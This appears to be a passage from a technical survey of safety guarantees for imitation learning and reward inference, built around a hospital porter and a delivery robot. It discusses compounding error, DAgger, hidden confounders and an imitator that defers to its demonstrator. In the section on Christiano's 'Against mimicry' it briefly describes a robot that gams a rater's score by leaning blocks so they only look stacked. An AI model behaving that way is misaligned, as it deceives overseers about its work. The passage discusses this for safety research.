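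By this measure, the standard models are fragile. If a model's policy changes continuously with the reward, as it does under Boltzmann rationality, the model cannot guarantee an error below 1 after even the slightest change in the observed policy. This is because, if the porter takes two routes 50.1% and 49.9% of the time, a tiny error in these figures is enough to reverse which route looks better.

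This result is less serious than it seems when the temperature is known. With τ = 1, the two routes differ by only 0.004 points, so choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference. The measure rescales every reward, so it gives this reversal the same weight as one between a good route and a disastrous one. If the temperature is unknown, the same frequencies are compatible with a large difference between the routes, so the fragility is a real problem.

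An error in the discount factor is harder to dismiss. Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong discount factor, however close to the true one, can lead to an error of at least 0.5, halfway to a complete reversal. For example, a reward of 9,000 for a trip through intensive care and one of −10,000 at the disinfection bay cancel if the discount factor is 0.9, but add up to −100 if it is 0.91. An observer who assumes the wrong factor may therefore think that a reward gives no reason to take or avoid route C when it gives a strong reason to do one or the other. Skalse and Abate also proved this result for small errors about how the environment responds to actions. The examples need huge rewards that almost cancel, so a limit on the size of rewards could exclude them, but the designer has to justify the limit.

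A wrong temperature, by contrast, changes only the scale of the inferred reward and leaves the ranking intact.

Assumptions about people can be wrong by more than these theorems require. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared simulated people with various known biases, and found that some biases made it easier to infer the reward and others made it harder. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality impaired the inference far more than the biases themselves. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for the only reward near enough for her to notice. An observer who assumes she looked further ahead concludes that she did not want the better reward beyond it.

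Inference can also go wrong when the algorithm makes false assumptions about her options. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention earlier work showing that such mistakes are sometimes catastrophic. If building work closed the main corridor on many of the recorded days, an algorithm that assumes it was always open will underrate route B.

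### Inferring constraints

A hospital that trusts its score may prefer to infer only the unwritten constraints that the porter obeys. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) presents a method for doing this when the designer knows the goal. The algorithm searches for ways to achieve the goal that score better than the demonstration. It classifies them as unsafe if the demonstrator could have used them and did not.

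This inference fails if the missing item is a benefit. The porter might take the basement corridor to collect returned blood units, but an algorithm that allows only for prohibitions would infer that the faster routes are forbidden. Her occasional trips through intensive care rule out a complete ban on route C, so any limit must be on how often she uses it.

Data from a single task usually fit many sets of constraints. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) point out that the learning algorithm then tends to forbid everything the demonstrator did not do. They combine demonstrations of several tasks that share the same constraints, so an action that is useless in one task may appear in another where it is useful.

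*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that the designer knows the demonstrators' goals. It first shows why ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is unsafe here. Suppose the porter wants to be fast but may pass through at most 0.6 wards per trip on average. As before, route A passes through no wards, B through one and C through two. Her best strategy is to take A 70% of the time and C 30%. An algorithm that explains this by a reward alone must rate A and C as equally good. Always taking C is then also optimal, but a robot that does so passes through two wards per trip, more than three times the limit.

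The same example undermines the earlier conclusion that a robot may freely change how often it takes each of an optimal porter's routes. That conclusion holds if each trip is valued on its own, but if the porter is keeping an average within a limit, the robot must take the routes in the same proportions as she does.

#### What demonstrations can certify

Lindner and colleagues assume that each constraint limits the average of a weighted sum of known features, and that all demonstrators obey the constraints. If two porters both stay within such a limit, any mixture of their feature averages does too. The algorithm therefore computes each porter's feature averages and accepts a policy only if the policy's averages equal some mixture of the porters' averages. Every accepted policy obeys the constraints, even if the porters were poor at their jobs.

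Suppose one porter averages 0.6 wards per trip and a second, with S = (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), averages 1.0. If wards are the only relevant feature, any robot that averages between 0.6 and 1.0 is safe. The fastest such robot takes A and C half the time each and scores 3.0, more than the second porter's 2.6. It can do this because one trip through C counts the same as two through B in the feature list. If the constraints could depend on the frequency of each route separately, the robot would have to use a mixture of the porters' strategies, and none of these scores above 2.6.

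A robot that averages 1.01 wards can't be certified as safe, because the true limit may be exactly 1.0, which fits both porters' behaviour perfectly. Lindner and colleagues proved that for any policy outside the certified set, there are goals and constraints under which every demonstrator behaved optimally and the policy is unsafe. A robot that averages 0.5 wards can't be certified either, because a rule might require someone to look in on the wards. If the hospital knows that passing through wards can only do harm, it can certify every robot that averages 1.0 or less.

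With one porter, the certified set contains only policies that match her features. If every route's frequency is a feature, it contains only exact imitation. The algebra behind Theorem 10 explains the resemblance to Carey's result and extends it to several demonstrators. If the implicit reward averages at least −k under each porter's strategy, it averages at least −k under every mixture of those strategies. For any other strategy, the worst-case average again has no lower limit.

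More porters therefore enlarge the set of safe departures, if the porters differ. Lindner and colleagues proved that if demonstrators pursue varied goals optimally or nearly optimally, the best certified policy eventually matches the best safe one. This result depends on future tasks resembling the demonstrators' goals and on having enough records to estimate each porter's averages. With one constraint, one feature scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and two porters, their bound requires about 185 trips from each porter to keep any violation below 0.1 with 95% confidence. In their tests on small grids and a driving simulation, the method produced safe behaviour and its constraints carried over to new tasks, while methods based on inverse reinforcement learning often produced unsafe policies.

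Certified sets can be too small for practical use, and some researchers accept more risk in exchange for reward. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, give the learner an observable reward and demonstrations of safe behaviour. Their method scores each action by combining its expected reward and estimated safety, so a high expected reward can offset some doubt about whether the action is safe.

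The certificate also depends on every demonstrator being safe. If the second porter's 1.0 wards per trip already breaks the rule, the certified set still includes her strategy and many mixtures close to it. A careless porter enlarges the set just as a careful porter with different goals does, and we cannot tell from the records alone which she is.

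## Imitators trained on finite data

When the implicit reward can be any function, only exact imitation has a guarantee, and no finite set of records reliably produces it. Suppose the hospital's robot copies the route frequencies in the porter's records. The chance that 100 records show exactly 50 trips on A, 40 on B and 10 on C is about one in 90. The chance of an exact match falls to about one in 890 with 1,000 records and one in 89,000 with 100,000. More records bring the robot closer to the porter, but an exact match becomes less likely because there are more ways to be slightly off.

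Theorem 10 therefore applies to almost every trained imitator. But if the implicit reward has a range of at most R, an imitator's extra loss is at most R times its total variation distance from the demonstrator. The robot's average distance from the porter is about 0.016 after 1,000 records and 0.0016 after 100,000, so its average extra loss is at most about 0.016R and 0.0016R, respectively.

The best-known guarantees for imitation learning all need some such limit. It is easy to miss because it usually appears among a paper's opening conventions, as a remark that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

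### How errors compound

Suppose a delivery takes the robot past twenty junctions, and the porter always turns the same way at each. At junctions on her path, the robot copies her 999 times in 1,000. When it turns the wrong way, it enters a corridor that she never used, and the records don't show how to get back. If it stays lost and loses one point at that junction and each later one, its expected loss is about 0.21 points per delivery. If it lost one point for each mistake and then returned to her path, the expected loss would be 0.02. For a robot that stays lost, doubling the route to forty junctions raises the expected loss to about 0.81, nearly four times as much.

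Supervised learning normally assumes that a system will meet the same kinds of situations in use as in training. But an imitator's own actions determine which situations it meets, so one mistake can lead to others. Researchers call this compounding error. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the worst-case loss grows with the square of the number of steps.

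The derivation is short. Suppose the task has T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. Let ε_t be the probability that the imitator's action at step t differs from hers, in the situations that she reaches. Until its first mistake, the imitator has done everything she would have done, so it is still in one of her situations. The probability that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t. After that it loses at most one point per step for the T − t + 1 steps that are left:

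$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,\varepsilon_t\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;T^2\varepsilon$$

where ε is the average of the ε_t. For twenty junctions and an ε of 0.001, the bound is 0.4.

One factor of T comes from the probability of at least one mistake, which is at most Tε. The other is the range of the reward, since a delivery with a mistake loses at most T points more than one without. This is the total variation bound again, applied to whole deliveries. If a step could lose up to C points, the bound would be CT²ε. Without any limit on C, the bound is infinite for every ε above zero, because a single mistake, such as taking a corridor that leads to the operating theatre, could lose any number of points.

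Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the example of a system that predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. Given the correct previous item, it is wrong 1% of the time. When it relies on its own predictions, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in a sequence of 100.

### Asking the demonstrator

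The imitator would perform better if its training data included the situations that its own mistakes lead to. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) to collect such data. It first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. It then runs that policy, has the demonstrator say what she would have done in each situation the policy reached, adds her answers to the data and trains again. After enough rounds, the data cover the situations the imitator tends to reach.

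Suppose the porter makes all the turns on a delivery herself. Now let the robot make the first turn and the porter the rest, then let the robot make the first two, and so on until it makes them all. Each change gives the robot one more of her turns, and she still makes any that remain. Let u be the most that a single wrong turn can add to the total cost if she takes over right after it. If ε is now the average probability of disagreement in the robot's own situations, the T changes add at most uTε.

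If the porter can get back from any wrong corridor within two junctions, u is 2, and the bound for the same ε of 0.001 falls from 0.4 to 0.04. Ross and colleagues' bound for the policy that DAgger finds adds a constant that does not grow with T, and its ε is the error of the best policy the system could have learned. DAgger did better than earlier methods in their tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros.

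The limit on reward now enters through u. If costs are between 0 and 1, u is at most T, and if it equals T, querying has gained nothing. If costs are unlimited, u may be infinite. When a robot carries an infection into the operating theatre, the porter cannot undo the harm by taking over at the door. Her demonstrations cannot show how large u is, because u has to cover every available action in every situation the robot reaches, including actions she would never take.

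Querying also requires the robot to act on its flawed policy in a real hospital before anyone can ask the porter about the results, so some of the hidden losses occur during training, before the robot imitates well. DAgger trains on disagreements with the porter regardless of their consequences, so taking the main corridor instead of the basement counts as much as entering the operating theatre.

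### How many demonstrations are enough

T²ε is only an upper bound on the loss from a given error, so a clever learner might still avoid it. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, proved that in the worst case no learner can. Their setting has a finite number of states |𝒮|, N demonstrations and T steps (the paper writes H for T), with rewards between 0 and 1 at every step. For any learning method there is some task and some demonstrator for which the expected shortfall is at least a constant times

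$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,T^2}{N}$$

Some states never appear in the data. If the demonstrator reaches a state once in N episodes on average, N demonstrations miss it with a probability of about 37%. With |𝒮| such states, the chance of reaching a missing one is on the order of |𝒮|/N at each step. The learner can only guess what to do there, and in the hardest tasks it cannot recover from a wrong guess before the episode ends. |𝒮|/N then takes the place of ε in T²ε.

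Plain behaviour cloning achieves the same rate when the demonstrator is deterministic, so it is already optimal in this worst case. Letting the learner query the demonstrator during N episodes does not improve the rate. DAgger's advantage depends on mistakes being recoverable, and in the hardest tasks they are not.

In a hospital with 50 locations and 20 steps per delivery, bringing the expression down to 0.2 would take about 100,000 recorded deliveries. Real tasks are usually easier, because the porter visits only a few locations often and a network can generalise from one corridor to a similar one.

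Rajaraman and colleagues obtained a better guarantee for a learner that knows how each action changes the state, for instance from an accurate simulator. Their algorithm copies the demonstrator in states where the data include her action. In the remaining states, it chooses actions that bring its overall visiting frequencies close to hers. For a deterministic demonstrator, the shortfall is at most on the order of |𝒮|T^{3/2}/N. With twenty steps, the factor that depends on T is about 89 instead of 400.

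The assumption that rewards are bounded matters more for this lower bound than for an upper bound. An infinite upper bound may only mean that the proof was loose. But multiplying every reward in a hard task by C also multiplies every learner's shortfall by C. If C has no limit, no method can guarantee a finite bound on its shortfall from any finite number of demonstrations.

### Training on the logarithmic loss

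Imitators usually train by minimising the logarithmic loss rather than the number of wrong predictions. This loss is the sum of ln(1/p) over all recorded steps, where p is the probability that the policy gave to the action the demonstrator took. Language models learn to predict text by minimising the same loss. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that using the logarithmic loss removes a factor of T from the usual guarantee for behaviour cloning.

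Suppose the learner chooses among M candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's own, and she is deterministic. The total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R. After n recorded episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{shortfall}\;\le\;\frac{8R}{n}\,\ln\frac{2M}{\delta}$$

With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 recorded deliveries, R = 20 and δ = 0.05, the robot falls short of the porter by at most 1.7 points per delivery.

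The proof treats each episode as a single object, as Carey does. Minimising the logarithmic loss means choosing the candidate that makes the recorded episodes most probable, and standard results then limit how far the imitator's distribution over whole episodes can be from the demonstrator's. This also limits the probability that the imitator deviates anywhere in an episode. That probability is the same in the demonstrator's episodes as in the imitator's, because the two coincide up to the first deviation, so it does not rise when the imitator moves from training to use. A deviation lowers the episode's total reward by at most R.

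The bound can still depend on T. If each step is worth up to one point, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T. If the policy also has a separate rule for each step, the number of candidates grows exponentially with T, so its logarithm grows in proportion to T and the bound grows with T squared. The result is therefore consistent with that of Rajaraman and colleagues, whose policies may differ at every step. Foster and colleagues also proved that a shortfall on the order of T/n is unavoidable in some tasks with only two states, two actions and two candidate policies, even if the learner can query the demonstrator.

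The porter in the original example mixes three routes, so she is not deterministic, and learning from her takes more data. The leading term of the bound is then proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\ln(M/\delta)}{n}}$$

where σ measures how much her random choices affect the total reward. To halve this term, the hospital needs four times as many records. If her routes are all equally good, σ is zero and the faster rate returns. If they differ greatly, σ can be as large as R/2.

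A finite R is therefore necessary whether or not the demonstrator randomises. It limits the total reward of every possible delivery, including those that pass through places the porter never goes. A smaller training loss makes those deliveries less likely but does not limit their total reward.

Foster and colleagues scaled the rewards to a fixed total in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that the imitators' shortfall did not grow with the length of the episode. Their results for generating text were less clear.

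The assumption that one candidate matches the demonstrator exactly is less plausible when the demonstrator is a human than when it is a trained policy, as in those experiments. If the robot's network cannot represent the porter's behaviour, some error remains however many records it trains on. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies methods for this case that let the learner run its own policy during training, so that it practises in the situations it will meet.

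### When actions are continuous

All these bounds depend on how often the imitator's action differs from the demonstrator's, which makes them useless when the action is a steering angle. The imitator almost never picks exactly the demonstrator's angle, so ε is 1 and T²ε exceeds the total loss possible on any drive. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that n exact samples of a simple function can be enough to predict it to within about 1/n on average, even though no prediction is exactly right.

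Simchowitz and colleagues proved that an imitator's small departures from the demonstrated actions can lead to an error that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that is exponentially stable both when left alone and when the demonstrator controls it. In an exponentially stable system, the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast.

The theorem covers imitators that they call simple:

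- The action depends only on the current state.
- The average action changes smoothly with the state.
- Any randomness is the same in every state.

An ordinary neural network that predicts one action at a time, with or without fixed random noise, fits this description. The learner is given only demonstrations, not the rules for how the system responds to its actions, and it cannot practise. The theorem applies however the learner is trained, so it also covers inverse reinforcement learning without practice, and even methods given the cost function.

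Let ε_n be the error that a good learner can reach in the demonstrator's situations after n demonstrations. For every method that produces simple imitators, some task in the family has an extra cost of at least

$$c\,\min\Bigl\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\;\frac{1}{ML^2}\Bigr\}$$

Here c is a constant, L limits how fast the imitator's average action can change with the state, and M limits how fast that rate of change can itself change. The factor 1.05^T is about 2.7 after 20 steps, 130 after 100, and more than 17,000 after 200. A robot that receives ten commands a second takes 200 steps in 20 seconds.

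#### Two trolleys that look alike

The proof uses two systems that cannot be distinguished using the demonstrations. They are like two makes of motorised trolley, each with a state consisting of a sideways drift and a wobble. Both trolleys settle down if left alone. On the first make, the drift would grow on its own, but the wobble stabilises it.

The demonstrator cancels the effect of the wobble on the drift. Her trolley never drifts, so the records show how she responds to wobble but not how she would respond to drift. An imitator that copies what it sees also cancels that effect, and so removes the mechanism that kept the first trolley straight. Its own response to drift, a, is then the only thing left to control it. With one choice of the constants in the proof, each step multiplies the drift by

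$$1.5+a\;\text{ on the first make},\qquad a-0.875\;\text{ on the second.}$$

A demonstrator who knows her trolley can remove any drift in one step by choosing a = −1.5 on the first make or a = 0.875 on the second. Either choice on the wrong trolley multiplies the size of the drift by about 2.4. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, multiplies it by about 1.19 on both makes, so the drift grows about thirtyfold in twenty steps. Doing nothing would be stable on both, but it would not imitate her response to the wobble.

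In the full proof, the first drift comes from an opening move that the imitator can learn only approximately. Smoothness then prevents the imitator from treating tiny drifts as a special case. The imitator needs to identify which trolley it has. If it could predict how the system responds to its actions, it could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable.

#### Imitators that escape

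Simchowitz and colleagues show that dropping any one of the three conditions can break this construction. They illustrate it with a simpler system in which the drift grows by a factor ρ at each step and the imitator does not know in which of two directions to correct. The right correction removes the drift, and the wrong one multiplies it by 2ρ.

An imitator that keeps track of time can try one correction on odd steps and the other on even steps, which removes the drift in at most two tries. A non-smooth imitator can choose the correction by the size of the drift, using bands that get narrower toward zero. A wrong correction then soon moves the drift into a band where the imitator applies the other correction.

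A third imitator tosses a coin at every step. The chance that it has not yet found the right correction halves with each step, but until it does, the drift is multiplied by 2ρ each time. This strategy keeps the expected cost low only because the cost is capped. Suppose the cost equals the drift up to a maximum of 1. With ρ = 1.5 and an initial drift of 0.001, the expected cost at any step never exceeds about 0.011. Without the cap, the expected cost grows by half at every step and passes 3 after twenty steps.

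These workarounds resemble methods that robotics engineers already use. In action chunking, the policy commits to several actions at once, so its actions depend on more than the current state. A diffusion policy produces actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, and its randomness can vary with the state. In simulations of the difficult system, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary behaviour cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Random actions beat all the learned policies because the system is stable and settles down when nobody steers it. During one training run of behaviour cloning, the error on held-out demonstrations fell while the policy performed worse when run.

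Sophisticated policies are not enough if a system is unstable when left alone. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed unstable systems in which the extra cost of every imitator that learns without practice grows at least in proportion to 2^T·ε_n until it reaches the ceiling, even if the demonstrator keeps the system stable.

If the demonstrator encounters a smooth enough spread of situations, for example because small random disturbances push her off course and she corrects them, the records include examples of how to recover. The error of plain behaviour cloning with a smooth policy then grows only linearly with the number of steps.

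Costs in these theorems lie between 0 and 1 per step and can change no faster than the state and action do. The second limit rules out narrow spikes of loss at the angle the imitator picks. The lower bound holds even under these limits. The favorable result for spread-out demonstrations depends on them, because without them an error of a thousandth of a degree could incur an arbitrarily large cost.

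### Information the imitator does not have

A porter may respond to things that the records leave out. Statisticians call such a factor a hidden confounder. Suppose each box of samples is either urgent or fragile. The porter can see which it is, and so will the robot when it goes to work, but the records list only her routes. They show route C on 70% of trips and route A on 30%. Two explanations fit:

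| Share of urgent boxes during recording | Porter's rule | Recorded routes |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Urgent through C, fragile through A | 70% C, 30% A |
| 30% | Urgent through A, fragile through C | 70% C, 30% A |

Suppose the right route for a box is worth 1 and the wrong route 0. If the first explanation is true but the robot adopts the second rule, it takes the wrong route on every trip and scores 0, the lowest possible score. The mistake would not show up in any number of records.

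Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version, which they call catastrophic imitation. They assume that the hidden factor can take at least as many values as there are actions, that it doesn't affect how actions change the state, and that nobody knows how common each value was during recording. Under these assumptions, two demonstrator policies, each optimal under its own reward, can produce identical records even though one of them is the worst possible policy under the other's reward.

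If the hospital knew that 70% of the boxes had been urgent, only the first rule would fit. But knowing the share is not always enough. If half the boxes had been urgent and the records showed each route half the time, both rules would fit. When the hidden factor is as common while the robot is in use as it was during recording, Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest randomly picking one of the policies that fit for each episode. In this example, a robot that did this would be right half the time on average.

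In the theorem, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the loss is at most one point per trip. If the implicit reward is unbounded, the loss could be any size, because the robot may match how often the porter takes each route and still send fragile boxes through intensive care, which she never did.

The outcome is much better if the hidden factor affects only the results of actions, not the reward. Suppose the porter knew each day whether a lift was working, and the hospital cares only about where the robot goes and what it does there. Tennenholtz and colleagues proved that any policy that reproduces the recorded visiting frequencies is then optimal, provided every condition the robot will meet also occurred during recording. A designer who leaves part of the reward unstated cannot easily know which case applies.

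They also found a method for using such records when the system can observe the true reward as it acts. The method reweights the recorded episodes to correct for the missing information and converges to an optimal policy. A hospital that can measure only speed can't use this method, because the true reward includes the part that nobody wrote down.

### An imitator that cannot match the human

Even with more data and fuller records, an imitator still has a different body from the person it copies. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano considers an AI system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Such a system is attractive because it would never do anything its user wouldn't, which would rule out most catastrophes in a way that is easy to understand.

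He thinks the most obvious objections have answers. If the user's situation differs from the machine's, the user can give demonstrations by remote control, and the system can learn to predict them from its own sensor readings. If people are bad at the task, the system can imitate a person helped by another AI system. The objection he considers serious is that a machine may be better than people at many things but still unable to match them at others.

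His example is a robot that learns to stack blocks. The human succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. The robot can stack the blocks too, but only in ten seconds. It can also knock the pile over almost exactly as the human does. Since it cannot copy a fast success, it has to approximate, and its behaviour depends on which approximation its designers choose:

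| What the designers optimise | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Probability of doing the same as the human | Always fails |
| KL divergence of the robot from the human | Always fails |
| Difficulty of telling the two apart (Jensen–Shannon divergence) | Always fails |
| Total variation distance | Any failure rate from 5% to 100% is equally good |
| Match in the average number of finished towers | Succeeds slowly 95% of the time, fails 5% |
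| A rater's score that depends mainly on a finished tower | Always succeeds slowly |

The first three results follow Christiano's account, and a short calculation gives the rest. An imitator that always fails has a KL divergence from the human of ln 20, or about 3 nats. A single slow success makes the divergence infinite, because the human never stacks slowly.

When hidden effects can only be harms, Carey's framework still provides a guarantee for a useless robot but not for the one people would want. The human sometimes fails, so a robot that always fails has a density ratio of 20 and an expected hidden loss of at most 20k. The human never stacks slowly, so the hidden loss of a robot that does has no upper limit.

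Engineers can still train robots to imitate people, but Christiano concludes that they should not expect a guarantee that the robot will never do something the human wouldn't. They shouldn't want one here either, because the desired behaviour is something the human never does.

He finds it most sensible to maximise something, even if the goal is imitation. A designer could infer what the human is trying to achieve, as inverse reinforcement learning does, and have the robot pursue it. Or a rater could score how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour, and the robot could maximise that score. Either method would favour slow stacking if the inferred goal included a finished tower or the rater valued one.

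The drawback is that the designers are again optimising a measure that may be wrong. A robot that maximises a rater's score might lean the blocks against each other so that they look stacked from the rater's side of the table. Christiano describes maximisation as the only fallback that researchers really understood when he wrote, but he still thought it was worth trying to repair direct imitation to avoid such problems.

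## Imitators that defer to the demonstrator when unsure

An imitator has to guess how to act in situations that its records of the demonstrator don't cover. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proposed an imitator that consults the demonstrator before acting. It acts alone only to the extent that every plausible model of her agrees, and otherwise she chooses the action. DAgger also consults the demonstrator, but it collects her answers after the robot has acted.

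Guarantees about compounding error usually assume that the task restarts, so that a driving system that crashes can begin again with a new car. In this setting, learning and acting happen in a single unbroken run with no separate training phase, and the demonstrator's choices may depend on the whole history so far.

### One decision, step by step

The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a starting weight, and the weights add up to 1. It then makes each decision in four steps:

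1. It updates the weights. For every action the demonstrator has chosen, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescales. The imitator's own actions do not count as evidence.
2. It ranks the models by weight and makes a shortlist. A model qualifies if its weight is at least η times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it, where η is a small number that the designer sets.
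3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model on the shortlist gives it.
4. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability θ, the query probability, it hands the decision to the demonstrator.

Suppose the hospital's robot has two models on its shortlist, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the first is the true one:

| | Route A | Route B | Route C | Total |
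|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model (true) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Second model | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Robot chooses alone | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Robot asks and the porter chooses | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Combined | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Density ratio to the porter | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | |

The robot goes through intensive care on 12% of trips, compared with 10% for the porter. An ordinary Bayesian imitator, which takes a weighted average of the two models, would go there on 18%.

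If the robot asks and the porter takes route A, the weights become 0.71 and 0.29. With η = 0.01, the second model drops off the shortlist after roughly 30 questions, which takes about 150 trips because the robot asks on one trip in five. After that, only the true model is left, and the robot imitates the porter exactly without asking.

### Why the density ratio stays small

No density ratio in the table exceeds 1.2, which is 1 plus the query probability. This holds whenever the true model is on the shortlist. The lowest probability on the shortlist, L(a), then cannot exceed the demonstrator's own probability D(a). The questions add θ times D(a), because she chooses as she always does. The combined probability is therefore

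$$S(a)\;=\;L(a)+\theta\,D(a)\;\le\;(1+\theta)\,D(a)$$

If the porter never enters the operating theatre, D(a) is zero for entering it, and the robot never enters it either. An ordinary learned imitator may still give that route a positive probability, so Cohen and colleagues later proposed using the conservative imitator as the reference policy for a KL penalty.

If all hidden effects are harms and they average at most k minutes per trip when the porter makes the trip, the robot's expected hidden loss on one trip is at most (1 + θ)k minutes. With k = 0.5 and θ = 0.2, that is 0.6 minutes.

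Over many steps, the factors multiply. If θ stays at 0.2 for a night of twenty trips, the robot may carry out some plans for the whole night up to 38 times as often as the porter. Because the query probability θ is never above 1, the robot is never more than 2^t times as likely as the porter to carry out a given sequence of t steps.

### The five theorems

In the theorems, w is the starting weight of the true model, and η must be smaller than w for them to be useful.

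| Theorem | What it states |
|---|---|
| 1 | The expected sum of θ³ over an unlimited run is finite. |
| 2 | The true model stays on the shortlist for the whole run with probability at least 1 − η/w. |
| 3 | If it does, the imitator's own action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's, in the sense that the cubes of the gaps have a finite expected sum. |
| 4 | If it does, the KL divergence of the imitator from the demonstrator over t steps grows no faster than t to the power 2/3, so the average per step goes to zero. |
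| 5 | If the demonstrator would be extremely unlikely to cause some event, the imitator is unlikely to cause it while the true model stays on the shortlist. |

The cube in Theorem 1 comes from how the imitator learns. Evidence shrinks the squared disagreement between plausible models, but the imitator gets evidence only when it asks, which happens with probability θ. This adds a third factor of θ. Even when the sum of cubes is finite, the imitator may keep asking questions forever. If θ fell as 1/√t, for example, the robot would ask about 200 questions in its first 10,000 trips and would continue to ask, though less and less often.

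Theorem 2 follows from a short argument. A model with a weight of at least η is always on the shortlist. When the demonstrator follows the true model, one divided by that model's weight never rises on average. It starts at 1/w, so the chance that it ever exceeds 1/η is at most η/w. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation, the true model's weight never falls, so the imitator never drops it.

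Theorem 4 limits the divergence in the direction that a safety guarantee needs, which ordinary prediction training does not.

### Events that the demonstrator would almost never cause

Unlike most guarantees for imitation, Theorem 5 does not assume a limit on how bad a mistake can be, because it only compares an event's probability under the imitator with its probability under the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues argue that this suits the real world better. People tolerate events with a one-in-ten chance, but they keep the probability of most devastating events well below 1%. A rise from 1% to 2% should therefore worry us much less than a rise from one in a billion to 1%. If the demonstrator never does something, the demonstrator may have an arbitrarily good reason.

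The bound is disappointingly weak. As the demonstrator's probability p of causing an event goes to zero, the bound on the imitator's probability of causing it falls only about as fast as a power of 1/ln(1/p). This is because an unlikely event may also be one in which the imitator asks the demonstrator far more often than expected, so many factors of 1 + θ multiply together.

Suppose the event has a hidden loss of k/p, which adds k to the demonstrator's average loss. If the imitator's probability of causing the event shrank only logarithmically, its expected loss would grow without limit as p went to zero. Theorem 5 alone therefore does not keep expected losses finite, even when no hidden effect is good. The factor of 2^t keeps them finite for a run of fixed length, because the expected loss while the true model stays on the shortlist is at most 2^t times k.

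But if the demonstrator randomises, the imitator may also drop the true model, with probability at most η/w. After that, it may do things she would never do, and no theorem limits the loss. By Carey's worst-case standard, even a tiny chance of unlimited loss leaves the imitator with no guarantee. The designer can make this chance very small by choosing a small η, but the imitator will then ask more questions.

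### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues illustrated the method by simulating an employee who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the employee says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3^12, or 531,441, possible models of her.

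A client leaves if the recommendations become more than 100 times as likely under some other set of tastes as under their own. A client who always wants a Michelin star leaves after a single restaurant without one.

With η at 10^−14, the imitator ran for 32,768 steps with each of 20 random seeds. It asked the employee 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run, and no client left. At the stated rates, clients request about 12,300 recommendations in a run, so the employee handled about 4% of them.

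At step 1,000 of one run, the shortlisted models assigned one recommendation for the second client probabilities ranging from 0.11 to 0.44. The imitator cautiously used the lowest value, so it had only a 0.11 probability of choosing that recommendation without deferring to the demonstrator.

These results are far better than the theorems promise. With 17 possible actions and equal starting weights, Theorem 1 limits the expected sum of θ³ to

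$$\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\eta^3}\Bigl(\frac{24}{w}+12\Bigr)\;\approx\;2\times10^{50}$$

The actual sum cannot have averaged much more than 487, since θ³ never exceeds θ and the sum of θ is the expected number of questions. With the same constants, Theorem 5 is weaker than the simple factor of 2^t for any run shorter than about 10^50 steps. Cohen and colleagues say they do not know whether better rates are possible. Theorem 2 is the useful result here, because it limits the chance of dropping the true model to less than one in a hundred million.

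The example is also easy, because the true employee is on the list by construction, her choices for each feature are independent, and she is always available. It includes no comparison with a simpler imitator that asks equally often, so it cannot show how much the clients' loyalty depends on using the lowest probability.

### Lost benefits

The conservative imitator limits how much more often it takes an action than the demonstrator does, but has no comparable limit on how much less often, so Theorem 10 still applies to it. In the first example, the robot takes A on 40% of trips instead of 50%. Suppose the implicit reward is 2m on A, zero on B and −10m on C. The porter's average is zero, but the robot's is 0.8m − 1.2m = −0.4m, which falls without limit as m grows.

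Caution can almost eliminate a rare benefit. Suppose the porter makes a valuable stop on one trip in a thousand, in response to something the robot cannot sense. The true model gives the stop a probability of 0.001, and another model on the shortlist gives it zero, so the robot never stops on its own. It asks the porter on one trip in a thousand, and the porter stops on one in a thousand of those, so the stop happens once in a million trips.

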